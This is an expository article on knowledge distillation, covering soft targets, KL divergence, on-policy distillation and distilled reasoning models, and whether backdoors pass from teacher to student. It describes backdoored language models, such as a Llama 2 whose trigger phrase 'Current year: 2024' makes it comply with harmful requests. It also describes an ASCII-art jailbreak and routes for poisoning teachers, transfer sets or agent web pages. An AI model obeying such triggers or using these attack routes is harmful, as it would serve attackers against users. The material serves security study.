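# Knowledge distillation as model compression, and what it means for security

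## Background: small models, adversarial inputs and backdoors

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model to imitate a larger one. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher. When distillation goes well, the student keeps most of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Developers use it to fit models onto phones and other small devices, and to reduce the cost of serving many users.

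Distillation is also a security matter because the student learns from a model that somebody else may have built. If an attacker has hidden a harmful behaviour in the teacher, a new student might or might not learn it. Researchers have published evidence for both outcomes.

### Parameters, logits and probabilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the network as a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds further parameters called biases, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the parameters, over many examples with known answers, until the network's predictions are close to those answers.

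Take a network that recognises traffic signs. Its last layer produces one raw score for each possible sign. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for option i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the options. Logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield" become probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Someone who sees all the probabilities, and not just the answer "stop", also learns that "speed limit" came second, well ahead of "yield". Distillation uses this extra information, often after flattening the probabilities by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature.

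A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 200-token reply therefore involves 200 sets of probabilities, but the reader sees only the chosen tokens.

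Every parameter takes up memory. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled a teacher with 8 billion parameters into a student with 3 billion. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the teacher needs about 16 gigabytes just to hold its parameters and the student about 6. Larger models are also slower, since a standard network uses all its parameters for each token it produces. Hardware that can train or run them is expensive to buy or rent. Gu and colleagues reported that in 2017, two days before the deadline of a big research conference, an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors cost $144 an hour, the most that Amazon's pricing allowed.

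### Ways to shrink a model

The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of methods for shrinking a model. Pruning removes weights, or whole blocks of them, that contribute little to the output. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two much thinner tables. Distillation trains a second, smaller model to imitate the first.

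Each method has drawbacks. According to the same survey, accuracy falls when quantisation goes very low, pruning scattered single weights needs special hardware, factorisation loses accuracy if the tables get too thin, and a distilled student may do badly on complex reasoning. Methods that take less work than distillation can also save more memory. Quantising the 8-billion-parameter teacher above to 4 bits, for example, would shrink it to roughly 4 gigabytes, which is less than the 3-billion-parameter student takes up at 16 bits. Developers can also combine methods. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) notes large savings from pruning and quantisation together, and developers can quantise a distilled student too.

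Sources differ on what "compression" covers. Some reference works use "model compression" only for methods that shrink the original network, and treat distillation separately because it leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a new model. The distillation literature mostly uses the wider sense. For example, *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) counts distillation as one of four categories of compression. *Compression Trinity* (2026) takes an intermediate position. The three methods in its title are sparsity (the result of pruning), quantisation and low-rank approximation, and it treats distillation as a complementary technique.

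The narrower usage is useful when discussing security. A pruned or quantised model still contains the original parameters, or approximations of them, so anything an attacker planted there probably survives unless the compression happens to damage it. A student has its own parameters and learns from the teacher only by training on what the teacher computes. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how much this training can transfer. The student need not be smaller than the teacher. In one of their set-ups, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, started both teacher and student from the same 3-billion-parameter model, so distillation transferred behaviour without any compression.

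### Adversarial inputs and backdoors

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly so that an untampered model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", meaning that the attacker looks for the small change that increases the model's error the most. The attack exploits a weakness that ordinary training left in the model.

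A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern in an image, a word, or some other condition. Unlike an adversarial input, a backdoor requires the attacker to interfere with the model or its training data.

Researchers have carried out both attacks on stop signs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports an adversarial attack in which a team put black and white stickers on a real sign in a calculated pattern. An ordinary road-sign classifier then mistook the sign for one the team had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. In the same year, Gu and colleagues carried out a backdoor attack by adding their own falsely labeled pictures to the training data. The classifier learned to read a stop sign as a speed limit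 whenever it carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note, while accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by less than 1%.

The same Post-it on a stop sign would probably not affect a classifier without the backdoor. An adversarial sticker pattern has to fool a model that was trained normally, so the attacker must calculate the pattern and has little choice in how it looks. A backdoor attacker has already altered the model during training and can pick almost any trigger, including one that nobody would notice.

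Language models are also vulnerable to both adversarial inputs and backdoors. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes an adversarial attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that would have refused the plain word gives the harmful answer. De Muri and colleagues tested a backdoored version of Meta's Llama 2 with the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024". Adding the phrase to a prompt makes the tampered model comply with some harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, but does not have this effect on an untampered Llama 2.

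NIST classifies adversarial inputs as "evasion" attacks, which happen when the model is already in use, and backdoors as "poisoning" attacks, which happen during training. It adds that a backdoor attacker normally has to plant the behaviour and later put the trigger into an input. With the year phrase, the attacker may not need the second step, because an innocent user might well type it.

The two attacks can blur. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, set three conditions for a real backdoor:

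- the tampered model handles clean inputs correctly almost every time
- the tampered model gives the attacker's chosen answer almost every time the trigger is present
- an untampered model rarely gives that answer when it meets the same trigger

Experimenters can easily forget the last condition. Wang and Zhao found that some published triggers for image models are such strong adversarial patterns that they fool clean models too. A student that responds to one of these triggers may not have inherited that behavior from its teacher. Testing the trigger on a clean model takes little effort, and a transfer result without that test deserves some suspicion.

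### Measuring a backdoor

Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears.

Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests, then copies each one and adds the trigger phrase to the copy. The model complies with 62 of the 100 triggered requests and 5 of the 100 clean ones, so its ASR is 62% and its FTR is 5%. Fu and colleagues also report the difference between the two rates, which they call the Conditional Gap. In this example it is 57 percentage points.

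The ASR can mislead on its own. Another model might comply with 62 triggered requests and 60 clean ones. Its ASR would be the same, but the trigger would have almost no effect. The likely explanation would be that the model's safety training was poor or had worn off, which is a problem but not a backdoor. Rates from small samples are also imprecise. With 100 inputs, a model whose true rate is 5% will quite often score 3 or 7, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

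Testing a language model also requires deciding whether each reply counts as harmful. De Muri and colleagues used 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the replies. The teacher with the year phrase as its trigger had an ASR of 21.0% and an FTR of 4.7%. The trigger therefore failed about four times in five even in the teacher, so a student's score may be low because there was little to inherit.

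The names of these two measures vary between papers. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports them as "Trigger ASR" and "Clean ASR".

Neither percentage measures how well the model does its ordinary job, which also matters to the attacker. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user tests the model on private data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so the attacker needs a model that passes. A user who tests only on clean inputs has no reason to suspect a good backdoored model, because it behaves normally on them.

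### Where an attacker can enter

Distilling a model requires a teacher, a transfer set and access to the teacher's outputs. An attacker can exploit any of the three, which correspond roughly to the attacker capabilities that NIST calls model control, training data control and query access.

Whoever uploads a teacher model to a public platform decides what goes into it. In the typical case Wang and Zhao describe, an attacker builds a backdoored teacher, publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Zenodo, and waits for somebody to download it. The user then chooses the student, the data and the training settings without any control by the attacker, who does not know who the user is. Platforms may scan uploaded files, but these scans do not test how the model behaves when it runs, so a backdoor in the weights can pass.

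The user mostly controls the transfer set, but usually picks an existing dataset rather than writing one. De Muri and colleagues point out that people tend to distil on a few well-known public datasets, such as Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots. An attacker can guess which dataset the user will pick and build the teacher's trigger from words that are common in it, without tampering with the data.

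Other attackers tamper with the data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows that poisoned images in the transfer set can be enough to give the student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. Fu and colleagues allow for the possibility that the teacher's publisher also supplies a dataset. A user who accepts both gives that publisher control of two of the three points, the teacher and the data.

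Access to the teacher's outputs is another entry point, and here the attacker may be the person doing the distilling. De Muri and colleagues distinguish between access to the teacher's text only, its logits, and its internal workings. A user who downloads a teacher has all three, and the publisher cannot revoke that access. With a commercial model that runs on the provider's own computers, the provider decides whether to return text alone or text with some of the probabilities. Anyone who wants to copy such a model must work from those outputs, and the victim is then the teacher's owner. An honest customer of the same service has to worry about the teacher instead, because they cannot inspect its parameters.

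An attacker can also corrupt the teacher's outputs before they reach the student. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers teachers that are agents, meaning models that browse the web and use software tools. The attacker tampers with a web page, the page misleads the teacher during a task, and the record of that task goes into the student's training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters or to the training data itself.

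## How distillation compresses a model

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. The average is usually more accurate than any single member, but every input has to go through every model. In 2006, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a single neural network to imitate an ensemble, a method they called "model compression". Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, report that the small networks in the 2006 work were often as accurate as the ensembles, despite having 1,000 times fewer parameters.

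The developer runs many unlabelled inputs, called the transfer set, through the big model and records its scores. The small model then trains on the same inputs, with the scores in place of labels. Because nobody has to label the inputs by hand, the transfer set can be much larger than the original training set. According to Ba and Caruana, the method works best when the transfer set is much larger.

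Ba and Caruana's speech-recognition experiment shows why someone might train a network on another model's scores even when correct labels are available. A small network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the correct labels. A network of about the same size, trained on the same recordings but with scores from an ensemble of nine larger networks, had an error rate of 21.6%. Training on the labels had therefore not produced the most accurate network possible at that size. The ensemble's error rate was 18.5%, and Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled recordings.

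### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft targets, so that it could also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to wrong answers. An ordinary label, which puts 100% on the right answer, is a hard target.

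Soft targets from a confident teacher are hard to learn from. On an image of a handwritten 2, the teacher might give a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. The ratio between them shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but both numbers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax makes them larger:

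pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "truck":

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft targets, T = 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| Soft targets, T = 4 | 0.562 | 0.341 | 0.098 |
| Soft targets, T = 20 | 0.383 | 0.347 | 0.270 |

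The hard label is the same for every cat photograph. From the soft targets at T = 4, the student also learns that this cat looks quite a lot like a dog, and that "dog" is about 3.5 times as likely as "truck". For a photograph of a cat asleep on a car bonnet, "truck" might be more likely than "dog". The T = 1 row contains the same information in principle, but a probability of 0.001 has almost no effect on training.

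### The distillation loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student's answers are from the targets. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For targets pᵢ and student probabilities qᵢ it is

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Hinton and his co-authors combined two of these, one for the correct label y and one for the teacher's soft targets:

L = α · H(y, q at temperature 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p at temperature T, q at temperature T)

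The number α sets the balance between the hard labels and the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the hard labels much less weight. They kept the labels because a small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its mistakes lean towards the right answer. If the transfer set has no hard labels, the developer drops the first term. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) reports that temperatures of 3, 4 and 5 are popular. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

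The factor T² corrects a side effect of the temperature. Training adjusts each of the student's logits according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit changes. Write zᵢ for the student's logits and vᵢ for the teacher's. The gradient of the soft-target term, before the correction, is

∂H/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

A higher temperature shrinks this gradient in two ways. It divides the gradient by T, and it flattens both sets of probabilities, which reduces the difference between qᵢ and pᵢ by roughly another factor of T. The gradient therefore falls roughly as 1/T². In the cat example, if the student's three logits are still equal, the gradient for "cat" has a size of 0.547 at T = 1 and 0.057 at T = 4. Without a correction, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 would cut the influence of the soft targets to about a tenth while leaving the influence of the hard labels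 unchanged. Multiplying the soft-target gradient by T² keeps the balance between the two roughly steady.

At high temperature, the loss turns into something simpler. When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If there are N classes, and each model's logits average to zero, then

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / N and pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T) / N

Substituting these into the gradient gives

∂H/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant 1/(N T²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², so training at a high temperature amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's. The approximation is already good at T = 20 in the cat example, where the teacher's logits minus their average are 3, 1 and −4. The formula gives probabilities of 0.383, 0.350 and 0.267, very close to the exact values in the table.

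Bucila's team matched logits directly, as did Ba and Caruana, who found that this worked better than every other loss they tried. Hinton and colleagues were less sure it was always best. Ordinary training puts almost no constraint on very negative logits, so they could be mostly noise, and a lower temperature largely removes their influence. In their tests, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A very small student seems to have no capacity to spare for the teacher's least important logits.

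### The MNIST experiments

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher had two layers of 1,200 units, or about 2.4 million parameters, and made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units, or about 1.3 million parameters, made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone. It made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

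The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the 146-error network was trained without the several techniques that kept the teacher from memorising its examples. Some of those techniques might have helped the smaller network too. But the soft targets did let the student benefit from the teacher's training on images shifted by up to two pixels, even though the student's transfer set contained no shifted images.

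The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of the 3s despite never having trained on one. Most of the errors occurred because the student had learned a bias for 3 that was much too low. A class's bias is a fixed amount that the network adds to its logit. After the researchers raised the bias for 3 by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and recognised 98.6% of the 3s. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test images, so 98.6% probably slightly overstates the student's accuracy.

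The student could do this because the soft targets for every other digit still included a probability for 3. That probability is higher for an 8 or a 2 with curves like those of a 3. Over thousands of images, the student can learn which strokes make a 3 without being shown one. The method has limits. With only 7s and 8s in the transfer set, the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar adjustment to the biases.

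The missing-digit result suggests that keeping a backdoor's trigger out of the transfer set may not stop the backdoor from passing to the student. It doesn't prove this, because a 3 shares strokes with other digits, while a trigger may share nothing with ordinary inputs.

The same paper reports a larger test on a speech-recognition model with about 85 million parameters, close to the one in Android's voice search. The original model classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten such models classified 61.1% correctly. A single student of the original size reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the ensemble's advantage with a tenth of the ensemble's parameters.

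### Forms of distillation

The methods described so far train the student to match the teacher's outputs. A developer can also train it to match the teacher's internal features, the values that the teacher computes in its middle layers. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes methods that align these values between teacher and student. The two models' layers usually differ in width, so the developer typically adds a small trainable conversion between them.

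With a language model, the developer also has to choose the source of the text that the student learns from. In sequence distillation, the teacher generates replies to a set of prompts, and the student learns to predict them token by token. This is ordinary training on another model's text. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in text from a person or the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token in it.

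| Form | Who writes the text | What the student matches | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching (classifiers) | No text needed | Class probabilities or logits | Probabilities or logits |
| Feature matching | Anyone | Values in the middle layers | The whole model |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | The tokens the teacher chose | Text only |
| Logit distillation | A person or the teacher | Probabilities for each next token | Probabilities for all tokens, or for the likeliest ones |
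| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for each next token | Probabilities for text the student wrote |

For a 200-token reply and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, sequence distillation gives the student 200 token choices to learn from, while logit distillation gives it 20 million probabilities, nearly all close to zero. Matching probabilities is easiest when both models use the same vocabulary. Sequence distillation doesn't require a shared vocabulary, and it works between models from different companies. The choice of method also affects security. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that a backdoor passed much more readily through probabilities than through text.

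### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Matching two sets of probabilities requires a measure of the distance between them. The standard one is KL divergence, which has two versions because it depends on which distribution comes first. With P for the teacher's distribution and Q for the student's:

Forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Minimizing Hinton's soft-target loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output distributions. The loss is a cross-entropy, which equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, and training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy.

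A student that could match its teacher perfectly would bring both versions to zero, so the choice would not matter. Small students cannot do this, and the two versions favour different compromises. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The meeting is on", with three tokens to choose from:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Purple | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | | |
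| Broad student | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow student | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.29 | 0.60 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student because it heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to a word the teacher is likely to produce, as the narrow student does with "Tuesday". Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student because it penalises a student for giving probability to words the teacher almost never produces, and the broad student would write "purple" one time in five.

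For a chatbot, missing one good phrasing is usually less serious than producing nonsense. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made this argument for reverse KL in *MiniLLM*. They distilled teachers of up to 13 billion parameters and outperformed standard methods on all five of their test sets. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that forward KL is better suited to translation, where few answers are acceptable, and reverse KL to dialogue.

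Reverse KL may reduce the diversity of the student's output. Gu, Dong and their co-authors found the loss negligible, but Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that diversity fell as they moved from forward to reverse KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on tokens other than the target. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the student has learned the teacher's full distribution.

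### On-policy distillation

Sequence and logit distillation usually train the student on text that it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. A student that makes an error in line two of a proof may then face a position that never came up in the teacher's proofs. Without training for that position, it is more likely to make further errors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from robotics research that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length of a reply can quadruple the total error.

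On-policy distillation trains the student in the positions it actually reaches:

1. The developer draws a prompt x from the transfer set.
2. The student writes a reply y, one token at a time.
3. The teacher reads the same prompt and reply, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions.
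5. The updated student writes a new reply to the next prompt, and the process repeats.

With reverse KL, the objective is to minimise

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₙ KL( Q(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ) ]

E is the average over prompts x from the transfer set and the student's replies y, |y| is the length of the reply, and the sum runs over the reply's tokens. Fu and colleagues used this version in their backdoor experiments. Agarwal and colleagues also allow forward KL, or a mixture of student-written text and fixed text.

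Their training treats the reply as given. It adjusts the student's probabilities at each position without accounting for how an early token affects what comes later. MiniLLM does account for this, but it needed several corrections to work. Without them, training favoured short replies until the student produced empty ones, and small students produced repetitive phrases that the teacher happened to score highly. MiniLLM therefore corrects for length and mixes some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's while the student writes.

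Agarwal and colleagues tested their method with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. With on-policy training, the students' average improvement over their starting point was 2.1 times as large as with older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. The students had already trained on the task, which the method requires because a teacher's corrections are of little use when the student writes gibberish.

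One drawback is that the teacher has to score new text throughout training, whereas a developer can store and reuse a fixed set of teacher replies. The teacher also has to judge text it would never have written. Song and Zheng cite evidence from mathematics that a teacher continues a student's work less accurately as that work gets longer.

On-policy training does not always need the full set of probabilities. The developer can compare the two models' probabilities for just the token that the student chose:

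r = log(p/q)

Training makes a token more likely if r is positive, meaning the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if r is negative. This requires only one number from the teacher per token, but Song and Zheng point out that making a bad token less likely does not indicate which token should replace it. They also describe substitutes for when the developer can see only the teacher's text, such as training a separate model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's and rewarding the student for replies that this model classifies as the teacher's.

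### What compression achieves now

The best-known recent example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model R1 works through problems in long written steps before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1 has 671 billion parameters and scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. DeepSeek released several much smaller students alongside R1 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It made them by sequence distillation, training existing open models, mainly from the Chinese Qwen family, on text from R1.

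The table gives DeepSeek's own scores for four of the students. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the first three. The last column has separate measurements from *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025). MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

| Student's parameters | MATH, DeepSeek's figure | AIME 2024, DeepSeek's figure | AIME, separate measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
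| 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 36.7% |
| 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 83.3% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept about nine tenths of R1's AIME score with about one twentieth of the parameters, according to DeepSeek's figures. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs 64 gigabytes, while R1 needs more than 1,300. The reduction in computation is smaller, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The smallest student lost far more on the hard test than on the easy one, so how much ability a compressed model keeps depends heavily on the test.

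The separate measurements differ from DeepSeek's by 11 to 19 points, some higher and some lower, and they rank the 1.5-billion-parameter student above the 7-billion one. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth more than three points. The scores show that the largest student is far better than the smallest, but they are too imprecise to rank neighbouring sizes.

The students were already working language models before DeepSeek's distillation, and some of their mathematical ability came from that earlier training. Distillation mostly added R1's way of working through a problem, so the students are not simply smaller versions of R1.

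DeepSeek also tried training a small model directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answering problems correctly, but distillation gave better results. Later work used both. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists DeepScaleR, which other developers made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. DeepScaleR scored 43.1% on AIME, compared with 28.9% for the original student.

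Transfer sets for this kind of distillation vary widely in size. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) mentions one with 3.2 million worked solutions and another with only 1,000 questions. The smaller set, s1K, was enough to produce a strong 32-billion-parameter model but worked less well on small models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on s1K at 6.7% on AIME, compared with 40.0% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. The two models started from different versions of Qwen, so the amount of data probably explains only part of the difference.

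Alibaba's Qwen3 models combine two of the forms. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six students with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, and teachers with 32 billion and 235 billion. The students first train on replies that the teachers wrote. They then write their own replies and train to match a teacher's logits. Mansurov and colleagues list Google's Gemma 3 as another recent family whose developers used distillation to improve the smaller models. Distillation is now a routine step in making small models, so a flaw that passes through it could spread widely.

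Mansurov and colleagues' results also suggest that a student can inherit an inflated test score without ever seeing the test. They trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and had it answer unrelated instructions. A 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on those answers improved from 26.3% to 31.3% on a part of GPQA. With a teacher that had not trained on the test, the score stayed at 26.3%. The evidence is modest because the gain is only about ten questions and guessing would score 25%.

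### Teachers that are too strong

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Cho and Hariharan distilled teachers of different sizes into the same 18-layer image classifier and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | | 30.24% | |
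| 18 layers | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| 34 layers | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| 50 layers | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

With the standard method, every student did slightly worse than a network trained on labels alone. Cho and Hariharan suspected that the student was too small to fit both the labels and the teacher, so matching the teacher more closely made it fit the labels less well. When they stopped distillation partway and finished training on labels only, all three students beat the labels-only network. The strongest teacher still produced the weakest student. The students differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the harm is small. More importantly, cutting the teacher's error by more than six points did not improve the student.

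Cho and Hariharan's measurements suggested that the student's limited capacity was the problem, since students matched the largest teachers least well. They also tested whether a very accurate teacher is so confident that its soft targets hardly differ from labels, but raising the temperature did not help. Distilling through a medium-sized model did not help either. Stopping the teacher's training early did help, because it left the teacher with a simpler solution that the student could imitate.

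Song and Zheng summarise 2025 work on language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's error. For a student of fixed size trained on a fixed number of tokens, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. The best teacher depends on the number of training tokens as well as the student's size. A larger teacher also costs more to run, which leaves less of a fixed budget for training the student, although a developer can spread the cost of making the teacher over several students. These results come from students trained on general web text and may not apply to on-policy distillation, where the training text changes as the student improves.

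### Students that disagree with their teachers

A student can score nearly as well as its teacher and still give different answers. Cho and Hariharan measured how often the two disagreed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One student disagreed with its teacher on 0.23% of the training images but 4.05% of the test images. With the largest teacher, the figures were 0.31% and 4.81%. A second, shallower student disagreed on 6.32% to 7.01% of the test images.

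In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found large differences between the predictions of students and teachers, even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher perfectly. They attributed these differences mainly to the difficulty of training, which often fails to find a solution that matches the teacher. They also found that a student that matches its teacher more closely is not always more accurate on new data.

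Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the teacher's behaviour a student has copied. Even if the two models agree closely on the transfer set, they can still differ on inputs outside it, which may well include an attacker's trigger.

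## Distillation as a defence against adversarial inputs

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) was the first proposal to use distillation for security. Its method, defensive distillation, trains one network to imitate another of the same size, with the aim of making the new network harder to fool with adversarial inputs rather than smaller. The method looked very strong until two other researchers broke it in 2016. A later method, adversarially robust distillation, has held up much better because it starts from a teacher that is already hard to fool.

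### Defensive distillation

Many attacks on image classifiers rely on gradients. For each pixel, the attacker computes how much a small change in that pixel would change the network's output, and then alters the pixels that affect it most. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that these attacks would be harder if small changes to a training image changed the output very little. They thought hard labels were part of the problem, because these push the network towards assigning all the probability to one class, even for a badly written 7 that looks like a 1.

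Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. The developer trains a first network on ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. The first network computes soft targets for all the training images at the same temperature.
3. The developer trains a second network, with the same architecture, on those images and soft targets, again at temperature T.
4. The second network goes into use at a temperature of 1.

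The researchers tested the method on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attack altered a few pixels by a large amount. It succeeded if the network gave the particular wrong answer that the attacker wanted after at most 112 changes. With 100 images and nine wrong answers for each, they made 900 attempts per network:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
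|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

A rate of 0.45% means that four of 900 attempts succeeded. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of as much as 10³⁰. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 after distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother.

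They acknowledged that other kinds of attack might still work, but doubted that an attacker could use knowledge of the defence to adapt. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes every pixel slightly.

### Why the gradients vanish

Let x be the value of one pixel. The rate at which the probability of class i changes with x is

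∂pᵢ/∂x = (pᵢ/T) Σⱼ pⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

Papernot and colleagues noted that the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to every pixel if the logits stay the same. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

A network trained at temperature T learns to produce logits about T times larger, because its logits are divided by T before the probabilities are computed. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks broke the defence, measured this on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

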